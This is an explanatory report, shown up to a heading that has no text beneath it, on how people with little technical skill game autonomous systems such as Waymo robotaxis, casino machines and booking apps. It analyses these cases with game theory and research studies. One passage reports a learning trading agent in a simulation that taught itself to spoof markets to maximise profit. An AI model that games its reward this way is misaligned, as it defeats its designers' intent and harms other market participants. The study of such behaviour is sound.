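# How people with little technical skill game autonomous systems in traffic, markets and online platforms

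## What it means to game a deployed autonomous system

Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, likes meeting Waymos, Alphabet's self-driving taxis, at stop signs. She pulls out ahead of them even when it is their turn. "I know that automatic car is gonna stop," she explained in a TikTok video, which InsideEVs covered in *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*.

A deployed autonomous system is software in live use that acts on its inputs without a person approving each action. Examples include the software that drives Waymo cars, the programs that quote prices on stock exchanges, the recommenders that rank songs and products, and the chat agents that sell things for online shops. Gaming such a system means getting an outcome its operator did not intend by giving it ordinary inputs that it accepts, such as a car moving forward in Rojas's case, without breaking into it.

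She had learned part of the car's policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Her best response is the action that gives her the best outcome, given the policy she knows the car follows. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) recounts Millard-Ball's game-theoretic point that the best response to a car that always yields is to go every time.

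Rojas is also a low-skill actor, meaning a person (or a simple bot) that needs no knowledge of machine learning and no unauthorised access. Much of the research on fooling AI concerns attackers with more knowledge or access. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes stickers that make an image classifier misread a road sign, and notes that designing them requires knowing the internals of the target model or a similar one. Real attackers may seldom use such methods. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that flags suspicious network traffic, cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever evaded detection by using a model's gradients (calculations of how small changes to an input affect the model's output). The practical attacks there are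 simple changes to the traffic that require no knowledge of the model. That is one narrow field, and intruders do not publish their methods, but the cases collected here also suggest that real attackers seldom rely on technical knowledge of the model.

The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming more narrowly in *The Algorithm Game*. In their account, an algorithm estimates a quality it cannot measure directly, such as a person's health, from stand-ins such as step counts. Gaming is a deliberate change in behaviour that alters the estimate but not the quality itself, such as strapping a fitness tracker to a dog. This definition fits fake listeners and fake reviews well. It fits Rojas badly, because the car correctly predicts that she will go, and she exploits its reaction. The wider definition covers both kinds of case. Like theirs, it implies no blame. Bambauer and Zarsky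 count exam coaching as gaming and describe gamers' motives as ranging from parasitic to noble.

### Break-ins, vandalism and reward hacking

The line between gaming a system and breaking into it is hard to draw in the case of John Kane, who found and used a bug in the Game King, a video-poker machine. *Computer Crime Law Goes to the Casino* (The Laboratorium, 2013) describes his method. He played one game at $1 stakes until he won a large hand, $820 in one instance. He then switched to another game and played until any win brought up the machine's "double-up" offer. Next he put in more money, left that game, raised the stake to $10 and went back to the first game, where the old win was still on the screen. When he pressed cash-out, the machine paid the hand again at the new stake, which came to $8,200.

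Every step was a button press that any customer could make, and Orrick (2013) noted that the government did not allege physical tampering. It still charged Kane and his friend Andre Nestor with exceeding their authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Prosecutors later moved to drop the hacking counts, according to Card Player's *Hacking Charges Dropped Against Two Men Who Allegedly Exploited Bug*, and Reason's *Video Poker 'Hackers' Cleared of Federal Charges* reported the end of the whole federal case. Calo and colleagues conclude from the case that exploiting a flaw is not hacking under that statute if the user circumvents no security protocol. They also point out that the decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent. Support for the rule is rather weak in any case, because the prosecutors withdrew those counts themselves.

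An Australian court reached the opposite result on similar facts. A man named Kennison closed his bank account, kept the card, and withdrew A$200 from a cash machine that was offline and paid anyone with a valid card and PIN. He argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine to do this. The High Court upheld his conviction for larceny, holding that a machine cannot give a bank's consent. The Laboratorium concludes that nobody can infer permission from a program's behaviour, since every exploit is by definition something the program allowed. This report counts both men as gamers, whether or not they were within their rights, because they gave the machine inputs it accepted and broke into nothing.

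Vandalism differs from gaming in that it would work on any object. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) describes how protesters smashed and burned a row of Waymos in June 2025. An ordinary petrol car would have burned too. According to a rumour, people had hailed the cars to the spot in order to destroy them, which would have made the hailing a form of gaming. Waymo told Futurism (*Waymo Halts Service in LA*) that the cars were already in the area and that it had no reason to believe the story.

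Gaming can be hard to separate from ordinary violence. Futurism described a man hammering on the windows of an occupied Waymo, which stayed put because the cars stop when a person is close. It got away only after a cheering crowd distracted him. The blows were violence, but the man could keep hitting the car because of its stopping policy, whereas a human driver would probably have left. A workable test is to treat as gaming whatever part of the outcome depends on how the system reacts. By this test, putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet, which Fortune (2023) reported from San Francisco, is entirely gaming.

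A third related case is a system that exploits its own reward. A trained program finds a way to score well that its designers did not want, and no outsider is involved. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways a measure can fail once somebody optimises for it. Only one of the four involves people who set out to game the measure.

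Reward hacking by one program can also be a way of gaming another. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built a simulated stock market with about a thousand simple traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book, the list of buy and sell offers waiting on an exchange. He first added a hand-written agent that spoofed, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand. Over 1,160 simulated market days, the order-book readers did worse and the simple traders did slightly better, presumably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning agent told only to maximise profit, and it learned to spoof on its own. For the agent's owner this is an unwanted route to reward, but it also games the ten order-book readers, because the agent feeds them ordinary orders and profits from their reaction.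 In the cases in later sections, a person does the gaming, sometimes with a simple bot.

### Why live systems invite it

A human driver at a stop sign might wave Rojas through or might accelerate, and she cannot tell which. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that machine decisions are more open to systematic gaming, because people apply different rules from one another and from one day to the next, whereas a machine at any given moment applies the same model to everybody. Deployment adds to this because a system in live use repeats its policy many times a day where anyone can watch. Someone whose experiment fails loses a few seconds or the price of a small order, and an experiment that succeeds will probably work again the next day.

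The best way to game a system depends partly on whether its operator or the people gaming it adapt faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models an operator who chooses a policy θ and a population that chooses its behaviour μ, where R(μ, θ) is the population's loss. If the operator updates slowly, people treat θ as fixed and choose the μ that minimises R(μ, θ), as spammers do with a filter that stays in place for months. If the operator retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the current filter will soon be replaced, so they do best by minimising R(μ, θ(μ)), where θ(μ) is the filter that their own behaviour will produce. In the model, the slower side leads because it can count on the other side's reaction.

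When a policy updates rapidly, people can still game it by targeting the way it updates instead of the current policy. The paper's real-world example is ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that fares rise. More surprisingly, the paper proves that for one standard type of classifier, the operator and the population are both better off when the population leads. These theorems rely on simplifying assumptions, including that the population learns well enough to match, over time, the best single choice in hindsight. Real people learn less consistently, but those with little technical skill do roughly proceed by trying things and keeping what works, which they can do without knowing what a classifier is.

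An autonomous system may be a fixed program, which somebody wrote by hand, or a learning system, whose policy a training process fitted to data. Kennison's cash machine was a fixed program. When offline, it would pay out up to A$200 against a valid card and PIN until a programmer changed the rule. For learning systems, Calo and colleagues distinguish between fooling a trained model with a misleading input and skewing the training so that the model learns the wrong thing. Where a system keeps learning from its users, ordinary users can skew its training by clicking, rating or listening, without going near the training computers.

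The contrast between fixed programs and trained models is less sharp in practice. To the people who encounter it, a model that its operator retrains twice a year looks just like a fixed program. The difference matters for repair, because an engineer can find and rewrite a bad line of code, but Calo and colleagues note that nobody can easily explain what the inner layers of a deep network are computing. The cases include both kinds. Some of the trading programs use hand-written rules, and the AI shop agents use trained models.

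The policies of deployed systems change over time, so Rojas's trick may eventually stop working. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the once deferential cars had become markedly more assertive, and some Austin residents quoted by InsideEVs thought so too.

*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) argues that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when the operator discloses a good deal about how they work. The paper disputes the position of companies and governments that cite gaming as a reason for secrecy. A set of successful cases cannot refute its argument, because the set leaves out the systems that people tried and failed to game. Such cases do show that secrecy protects gameable systems poorly, since Rojas and Kane succeeded without being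 given a manual.

### The gamer's accounts

It helps to have one way of comparing a stop sign with a stock exchange. The following formula is a bookkeeping device of this text, not a published result:

profit = N(g − c) − qF

N is the number of attempts before something or someone stops the actor, g is the gain from each attempt, c is the cost of each attempt, q is the chance of a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty. As an invented example, suppose a trick earns $10 and costs $2 per attempt, it works 200 times, and the actor runs a 5% risk of a $4,000 fine. The profit is 200 × $8 − $200, or $1,400. A defence can change any of four quantities, and each of the changes below would alone bring that profit to zero.

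| Quantity | At the start | At zero profit | What an operator might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, gain per attempt | $10 | $3 | shrink what one action can trigger |
| c, cost per attempt | $2 | $9 | charge a deposit, add a delay, ask for identification |
| N, number of attempts | 200 | 25 | watch for repetition, set a loss cap |
| qF, expected penalty | $200 | $1,600 | trace accounts to people and pursue them |

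A loss cap is a fixed limit on what a system can lose, pay out or give away before it stops or a person steps in. A cap is useful because the actor's profit grows with the number of attempts, N, while the expected fine stays the same. If nobody interrupts the trick and N reaches 2,000, the profit is $15,800 and the expected fine is still only $200. N counts an actor's attempts across all accounts, so blocking one account does little to stop someone who can open another for free.

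The countermoves that Bambauer and Zarsky list fit the same frame. Adding randomness to decisions lowers the average g, changing the model often cuts N, and relying on traits that people cannot easily alter raises c. Few of the measures in the table involve better machine learning, which agrees with *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023). That paper surveys supposedly real-world attacks on models, most of them from a public list that the research organisation MITRE keeps. In some of these cases, existing techniques outside machine learning could largely have dealt with the risk.

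The formula is incomplete. Its quantities are not independent, because more attempts usually make a penalty more likely. A protester's g is not money, and a higher c generally burdens honest customers too, who get nothing for it. For Rojas, g is a few seconds, c is close to nothing, and qF is negligible unless a police officer is watching, so the sum is positive at any N.

### Which cases, and which are missing

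Each case in this report had to involve a real system in live use, ordinary inputs, and an outcome that somebody documented. The last condition excludes successful gaming that nobody noticed, and there may be a lot of it.

Finance offers one of the few estimates of how much manipulation goes undetected. *Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) examines traders who push a share's price up or down just before the market closes. Using prosecutions on four US and Canadian exchanges, it estimates that for every prosecuted instance, about 308 to 326 others went undetected or unprosecuted. Because undetected cases can't be observed, the paper fits two models together, one of who manipulates and one of who gets caught. This method needs at least one factor that affects manipulation but not detection, or the reverse, and the estimate is unreliable if that assumption is wrong.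 The ratio applies to closing-price manipulation, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio at stop signs or on music services.

Their invented example of the bias applies better here. It has 50 clever people and 50 less clever ones, with ten manipulators in each group. The authorities convict nine of the less clever manipulators and one of the clever ones. Anyone who relies on the convictions will conclude that 10% of people manipulate, when 20% do, and that the less clever are nine times as likely to manipulate (18% against 2%), when both groups do so at the same rate.

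A collection of low-skill cases has this weakness. It probably contains too many people who were clumsy or greedy, or who posted a video, as Rojas did. It will tend to overstate q, since prosecution is one of the main ways a case gets into the record, and it can't show N for people who are still gaming a system. Evidence about defences has the same problem. When reports of a trick stop after an operator changes something, the trick may have stopped working, or the people using it may have become harder to see.

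## Drivers and pedestrians who take the right of way from robotaxis

### The crossing game

When Rojas pulls out ahead of a Waymo, she is playing a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game to work out how pedestrians would treat self-driving cars at crosswalks. The table below illustrates the logic with numbers invented for this report. Each cell gives the seconds the person loses, then the seconds the car loses, and a crash counts as 1,000 seconds.

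| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0 / 4 |
| Person waits | 4 / 0 | 6 / 6 |

Suppose the car yields with probability p. A person who goes first then loses 1,000(1 − p) seconds on average, while a person who waits loses 4(1 − p) + 6p seconds. Going first loses less time only when p exceeds about 0.994. A human driver who gives way 95 times in 100 is well below that threshold, since the other person would lose 50 seconds on average by going first and about 6 by waiting. If the car yields every time, going first loses no time and is the person's best response. The car cannot do better by changing its own move, because not yielding to someone who always goes means a crash.

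Most people would wait far longer than 1,000 seconds to avoid a crash. For someone willing to wait a million seconds, waiting would still be the better choice if drivers refused to yield only once in about 170,000 encounters. Human drivers can therefore keep their right of way by being slightly unreliable, without being aggressive. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) says pedestrians wait even when they have priority because the driver might be drunk or not paying attention, but a robotaxi removes that doubt.

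Millard-Ball predicted that people would cross city streets at will, and that some would learn to step out abruptly because cautious cars slow down for unpredictable people. He expected cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane, and thought self-driving cars might cut in front of one another, each relying on the other to brake. He also predicted that the cars would be slow in dense city centres and that some trips would shift to walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz, his university at the time, added that this disadvantage might hold back adoption of the cars.

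The argument holds only if the car has room to brake and the person knows that no human is driving. In The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball cautions that people may keep waiting during a slow rollout, when they can't tell which cars drive themselves. He also mentions ways cities can discourage people from going first, including fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) modifies the payoffs in its model to reward people for yielding even when the car would have stopped. In the resulting equilibrium, the cyclists yield and the cars go.

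### How closely drivers cut in

Some of the best measurements concern drivers who change lanes. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver cut in just ahead of the robotaxi, or ahead of a human-driven car within 75 metres of the robotaxi. They mainly measured the accepted gap, the distance in front of another vehicle that a driver judges large enough to move into.

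| | Ahead of the robotaxi | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median accepted gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

In the recordings, drivers who cut in left robotaxis less room than they left other cars. The difference remained when the comparison covered only similar speeds (7.51 m for robotaxis, 9.25 m for other cars), but it is small relative to how much gaps vary between drivers. The counts do not show whether drivers cut in on robotaxis more often, because each recording has one robotaxi and may have many other cars.

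Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may have adjusted, perhaps without noticing, to a car that brakes smoothly and reliably. They count the larger speed difference as evidence of exploitation because, they argue, drivers approach the robotaxi at a higher closing speed. But in the paper's own data, the car cutting in was usually faster than the robotaxi behind it, so the gap between them was growing. In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the robotaxi, the gap was not closing.

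That makes a short gap much less dangerous. A driver who merges 7.58 m ahead while travelling 6.9 km/h faster gains another 1.9 m every second. If everyone held their speed, the typical gap ahead of the robotaxi would match the typical gap ahead of a human driver after about 2.3 seconds and be larger from then on. Drivers who were counting on the robotaxi's brakes should also leave more gaps under 5 m than they leave ahead of human drivers, but they left fewer, which fits badly with exploitation. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the robotaxi's braking stops such gaps from lasting, which is possible. Over the two seconds after a cut-in, the robotaxi typically slowed by 2.4 km/h and a human driver by 1.4 km/h, so any advantage drivers took of the robotaxi was usually very small.

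Some drivers took more room. In one case the paper replays, the merging driver braked after moving over, which shrank the gap from 12 m to 5 m. At the worst moment the two cars were 1.1 seconds from a collision. Within three seconds the robotaxi had braked enough to raise that margin to more than three seconds, although the gap was still only 5.5 m. Anyone who does this on purpose is gaming the car, but medians can't show how many drivers do it deliberately.

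The data have other weaknesses. The robotaxi keeps a longer distance from the car in front, which may create the space for these manoeuvres. The paper also reports a median minimum distance of 12.10 m for the cut-ins ahead of the robotaxi. This is larger than the distance it reports for one moment of the manoeuvre, which is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper. On balance, drivers probably merge somewhat closer to robotaxis, and most of them probably judge the risk correctly.

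An experiment on US highways found no significant difference in cut-ins. In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) describe driving a Cadillac 48 times around a fixed loop in Maryland in 2019 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. On a third of the trips the car looked ordinary. On the others it had a fake equipment pod on the roof, the words "self-driving" on its sides and rear, and a lit sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". In each of these three conditions, the researcher at the wheel drove by hand on half the trips and, on the other half, kept both hands out of sight while a driver-assistance system steered and held the speed limit.

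A cut-in was defined as a car entering the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the Cadillac. Cut-ins made up 117 of 869 lane entries (13.5%) when the Cadillac had signs and 51 of 431 (11.8%) when it had none. The shares for tailgating were 12.2% with signs and 11.1% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, a rough calculation from the cut-in counts gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

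The signs did change other behaviour. About 30% of passing drivers stared at the car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% when it looked ordinary. Drivers also took longer to pass it and were more likely to move a lane further away (4.8% against 2.5%). Fewer tailgated it when the sign read "Automation ON" (9.8%) than "Automation OFF" (14.1%). The car looked almost identical in both cases, so some drivers seem to have reacted to the words. They were apparently curious or wary, and showed no sign of trying to take advantage of the car.

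The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nobody was testing self-driving cars around Washington in 2019, so most of these drivers had probably never encountered one, and people can exploit a car's behavior only if they know how it behaves. The Cadillac also stayed mostly in the right-hand lane and didn't yield in any unusual way that other drivers could have discovered. Waymo's recordings came from San Francisco and Phoenix, where drivers had some chance to learn how the cars behave.

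### What people have heard about the car

If knowledge matters, telling people how a car drives should change what they do. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* with 18 men on a quiet Dutch road. A professional driver approached each participant's parked car at 40 km/h in a Toyota Prius. On some runs the Prius looked like an ordinary car, and on others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "self-driving" sticker. The participant lowered his hand to mark the last moment at which he would still have pulled out in front of it.

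The men accepted smaller gaps ahead of the apparently self-driving car. Before the last three runs with that version, the researchers told about half of them in a note that the car drove safely and could predict what other road users would do. The smallest gap this group would accept then fell on average from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, a difference of about 14 metres at that speed. The researchers warned the others in a note that the car might misread its surroundings, but this had no significant effect.

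Lowering a hand is different from driving into traffic, but the participants did overtake the Prius for real, and they returned to the lane closer in front of it when it looked self-driving. They followed it at the same distance whether or not it looked self-driving.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found that people's overtaking decisions did not detectably change when they believed an oncoming car was driving itself. In a driving simulator, 30 people repeatedly decided whether to overtake a slow car while another car came towards them, making 3,438 decisions in total. In one session they believed that the oncoming car was driving itself, and in the other that the experimenter was driving it from a second set of controls, which were in fact unplugged. The same program drove the car both times.

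The paper suggests that the mixed results might be explained by what participants were told, since differences appeared only in studies that had described how the automated car behaves. The Dutch field test doesn't quite fit, because its gaps were already smaller before anyone received a note. But those participants knew which car was supposed to be self-driving, and 12 of the 18 worked in science, technology or engineering, so they may have arrived with expectations. The manoeuvres also differ, and a car that brakes readily helps someone pulling out in front of it more than someone who meets it head-on. In the simulator, the oncoming car sometimes braked hard for two seconds, but this didn't affect decisions either, possibly because people could not see the braking from 240 metres or more.

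People seem to take more advantage of an automated car when they expect it to give way. They can get that expectation from a researcher's note, experience or the internet. Rojas's TikTok video, for example, could give viewers that expectation.

### Pedestrians and a credible threat

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, gave a small self-driving vehicle a way to contest the right of way with pedestrians. (This is Rakshit Soni, not the Shubham Soni who led the Dutch field test.) Their method, Sequential Chicken, treats an encounter as a series of turns in which the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose to move slowly or fast. A computer works backwards from the possible endings to find the best choice at every position. The best choice for both sides is partly random. Each side's chance of slowing down on any one turn rises towards one half as they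 get closer, and its chance of having slowed at least once approaches certainty without reaching it. The small remaining chance that the vehicle won't slow down is the threat, as it is with a human driver who very occasionally fails to yield.

For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second. They also slowed the pedestrians by making them put one foot on every floor tile. Each of the 27 pedestrians crossed 20 times, and together they won 57% of the contested moments. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost, which pushed the results towards even.

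The participants had little fear of a collision. Their behaviour fitted a crash cost of three seconds, although the vehicle's program assumed 100 and people in real traffic would presumably act as if it were millions. In the table above, a crash cost of three seconds makes going first the person's best choice whatever the car does. The participants had good reason to be bold, because the vehicle was barely moving and an operator on board held a switch that cut its power. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, so they were exploiting the human safeguard rather than the program.

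Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle may not need to threaten a crash, because coming uncomfortably close to people is a milder penalty that it could impose more often. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether self-driving cars should vary their behaviour a little so that drivers can't exploit them systematically. In both cases, the operator would have to defend a policy of sometimes frightening people on purpose, and a single injury could force it to end that policy.

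### Punishing drivers who push in

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a different approach, in which the car gives way and retaliates later. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and a computer-driven car started on opposite sides of a one-lane bridge. The car closer to the bridge had the right of way. Each round paid $0.13, minus $0.01 for every two seconds the participant took to get across.

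For 18 control participants, the computer's car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it out of turn. For 37 others, the car's behavior depended on the previous round. It was just as cautious after a fair round, but if the person had gone out of turn, it took the bridge first in the next round and blocked the way for about 18 seconds, until the person could earn no more than $0.02.

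A Stackelberg game is one in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then responds to it. Here the car is the leader. If π is its policy and M(π) is the person's best response, the punishment policy solves

maximise V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_person(π, M(π)) ≤ $0.02

where V is the expected reward for each side. The car thus does as well for itself as it can while holding the person to the cap. If the cap is removed, the best policy for the car is to push in every time, so the cautious version was giving up money to be polite. The harshest punishment would be to block the person for ever.

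In the simplified game the researchers used to compute the policy, a person earned about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for waiting, so pushing in gained about 2 cents but cost 8 to 10 cents in the next round.

About 15% of participants in each group never pushed in. All 16 of the remaining control participants did it more than once. Of the 31 people in the punishment group who pushed in, 14 stopped after the first time and 17 did it again, though most gave up after a few punished rounds. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). Punishment also affected how people saw their own driving. In the punishment group, 73% called it fair, compared with 32% of the control group, many of whom knew that they were taking advantage. The car also honked when somebody pushed in and throughout each punishment round. The researchers did not test the horn separately, so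 it may explain part of the effect. They noticed that without the honking, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did.

A real car could hardly punish anyone this way. Participants met the same car again within seconds, and it could identify them. Rojas will usually meet a different Waymo with a different passenger, perhaps days later. The operator could in principle track her number plate across the fleet, but it would then be keeping a list of people to obstruct. The passenger and everyone stuck behind would also lose 18 seconds. If Rojas had forgotten the earlier incident, she would see a robotaxi blocking the road for no apparent reason. Cooper and colleagues leave open how such a policy would work with a production car's safety rules. Scale is also a problem, since their simplified game, with four positions per car, already needed a decision tree of 2.6 million nodes.

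A traffic fine would be a more practical deterrent because it doesn't depend on the two cars meeting again. But someone would still have to pursue a driver whose offence delayed a robotaxi by a few seconds.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo has made its cars give way less readily. Bindley quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, as saying that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo could not expand in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change, and that cars that are too passive disrupt everyone else. Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of being taken advantage of, but Waymo did not say it made the change because people were exploiting the cars.

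In the WUKY radio interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley says that when a Waymo and another car arrived at a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to always let the other driver go. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn.

One San Franciscan complained to Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. Others reported lane changes without a signal and rolling stops, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Police in nearby San Bruno pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it under California law at the time. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents but said that road rules sometimes conflict, as when a car can only pass a stopped truck by crossing a double yellow line. At least one regular passenger was pleased because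 she could now take a Waymo downtown without getting stuck.

Waymo also told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new driving style, and neither the article nor the interview includes any measurement of how other drivers responded to it. Researchers could measure this by running the cut-in detector on recordings from before and after the change. Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings from a 2021 dataset, which could serve as the earlier set.

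The crossing game suggests that the change will have a limited effect. A Waymo that sets off promptly no longer loses its turn to people who are merely quicker, but it presumably still brakes for a driver who is already moving across its path. Rojas can therefore still win by going first. The car's assertiveness deters her only if she is unsure that it will stop and unwilling to test it.

A driving simulator study, *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), provides some evidence that assertiveness helps. Participants waited to pull out of a side road into traffic that included automated cars. Reddy varied how defensively those cars drove and whether participants could recognise them.

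| | Defensive automated cars | Less defensive automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers can recognise them | smaller accepted gaps | larger accepted gaps |
| Drivers cannot recognise them | larger accepted gaps | smaller accepted gaps |

When drivers recognised the automated cars, they behaved much as expected from the game, taking the right of way more often from deferential cars and less often from the others. Drivers who didn't recognise them tended to copy the driving style around them. Assertive automated cars delayed the people waiting to pull out. In Reddy's traffic simulation, where three in four cars were automated and drove less defensively, delays on the side road were up to 75% longer once he allowed for the change in drivers' behaviour.

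### Whether to label self-driving cars

Reddy's results are relevant to the dispute over whether self-driving cars should be labelled. Supporters argue that people can interact more safely with a car if they know what to expect from it, while opponents argue that a label shows people like Rojas which cars they can push in front of. In the simulator, a label would have put a deferential car at a disadvantage and helped an assertive one, so it makes little sense to decide on labels without also deciding how the cars should drive.

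Other evidence is limited. The Maryland drivers kept further away from the labelled Cadillac and did not cut in on it significantly more often, but the car was a novelty to them. Jenness and colleagues conclude that it is not yet clear whether making such cars easy to identify would improve safety, and they expect that drivers may adapt as the cars become common. According to Soni and colleagues, there is no consensus in research on pedestrians and cyclists either, and one earlier simulator study found that making an automated car recognisable did not affect other drivers.

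Labels matter less for robotaxis than for privately owned cars that look ordinary and drive themselves only some of the time, because anyone who knows what the sensors on a robotaxi's roof are for can already recognize one. On the private cars, a fixed label would often be wrong, but a lit sign like the one on the Cadillac would at least show when the car is driving itself.

Even an accurate label shows only that software is driving, not whose software it is or which version. Waymo's cars now yield less readily than they used to, but they look the same. A driver who learned from the older cars that Waymos always wait could now pull out in front of one that has already started to move.

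## People who immobilise robotaxis with cones, blockades and false bookings

Waymo's cars may take their turn more readily than they used to, but they still stop for a person who stands in front of them. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) explains that self-driving cars generally stay put while someone is close by. They also keep out of any space that traffic cones mark as closed. Both rules prevent accidents, but a robotaxi has no driver to lift a cone off the bonnet or judge whether a person at the window wants directions or means harm, so it waits until the cone or the person has gone.

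In October 2025, a resident of a dead-end street in San Francisco tried to keep Waymos out with cones, after complaints to engineers and the city's 311 line had apparently got nowhere. According to Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*, the resident added a sign asking human drivers to move the cones, drive in and put them back, hoping that a Waymo would treat the street as closed.

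### Cones on the bonnet

A group called Safe Street Rebel made the cone a form of protest in July 2023, when California's Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could run driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. In a video that Fortune quoted, the group told viewers to find a cone, place it gently on a car's bonnet and make sure the car was empty. The group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare" (Fortune, 2024).

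NPR (2023) described two masked people carrying a cone into a busy street and setting it on a driverless car. The car's side lights began to flash orange, and it would not move again until somebody removed the cone. The pair checked that nobody was inside and left on electric bikes.

The activists paid nothing for the cone and placed it in a few seconds, while the operator had to send someone to the car. The activists gained attention in the days before the commission's hearing. A stopped car in a busy street also holds up other traffic, which was one of the things they were protesting. Their video later disappeared from TikTok, but copies stayed on other platforms.

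Cruise lost its licence that October for a different reason. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and officials thought the company had not told them enough about it.

### Fifty bookings for one street

At dusk one day in July 2025, 50 people ordered Waymos at the same time on what Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, called San Francisco's longest dead-end street. Nobody got in. According to Walz's posts, quoted in Bedigan's *Road to nowhere* (2025), the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee. Waymo eventually switched off all rides within two blocks until the morning. Walz went public only in October, and SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead-End SF Street In Prankster's DDoS Attack* (2025) remarks that he may have risked a ban from the service by doing so.

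This trick targets the booking system, not the car's driving. The software that assigns cars treats each request as a passenger, and each car waits for its passenger to appear. Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a server so many requests that it cannot serve anyone else. The participants used the app exactly as customers do, so better protection against intruders would not have stopped them, although Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered*, presents the prank as evidence that robotaxis need better cybersecurity and notes that California already requires operators to comply with federal guidance on it. Walz also compared the prank to the end of a big concert, which is more apt because 50 pranksters' requests look much like those of 50 people who want to go home until nobody gets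 in.

The prank cost its participants $250 in fees. If all 50 cars came and waited ten minutes, Waymo lost a little over eight hours of car time, plus the driving there and back. That is about $30 per hour of waiting, so the fees may have covered a fair part of the loss. Charging a fee also has an advantage over blocking accounts, because one person with 50 accounts would pay as much as 50 friends. Nearby residents who couldn't get a Waymo all night received nothing.

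Walz wrote that Waymo "eventually" disabled the rides, which suggests the limit took a while to start. A limit on pick-ups would also do little about cars that are only passing through. On July 4, 2026, with no prankster involved, Waymos stalled in traffic lanes around San Francisco's fireworks. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie blamed the cars for "bringing traffic to a standstill". Lurie asked California to make operators prove they can handle such breakdowns before they deploy. Waymo replied that it had successfully served several of the city's big events, including World Cup games. Operators therefore have a reason to fix the weakness Walz exploited even if nobody repeats his prank.

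### Passengers in a car that will not leave

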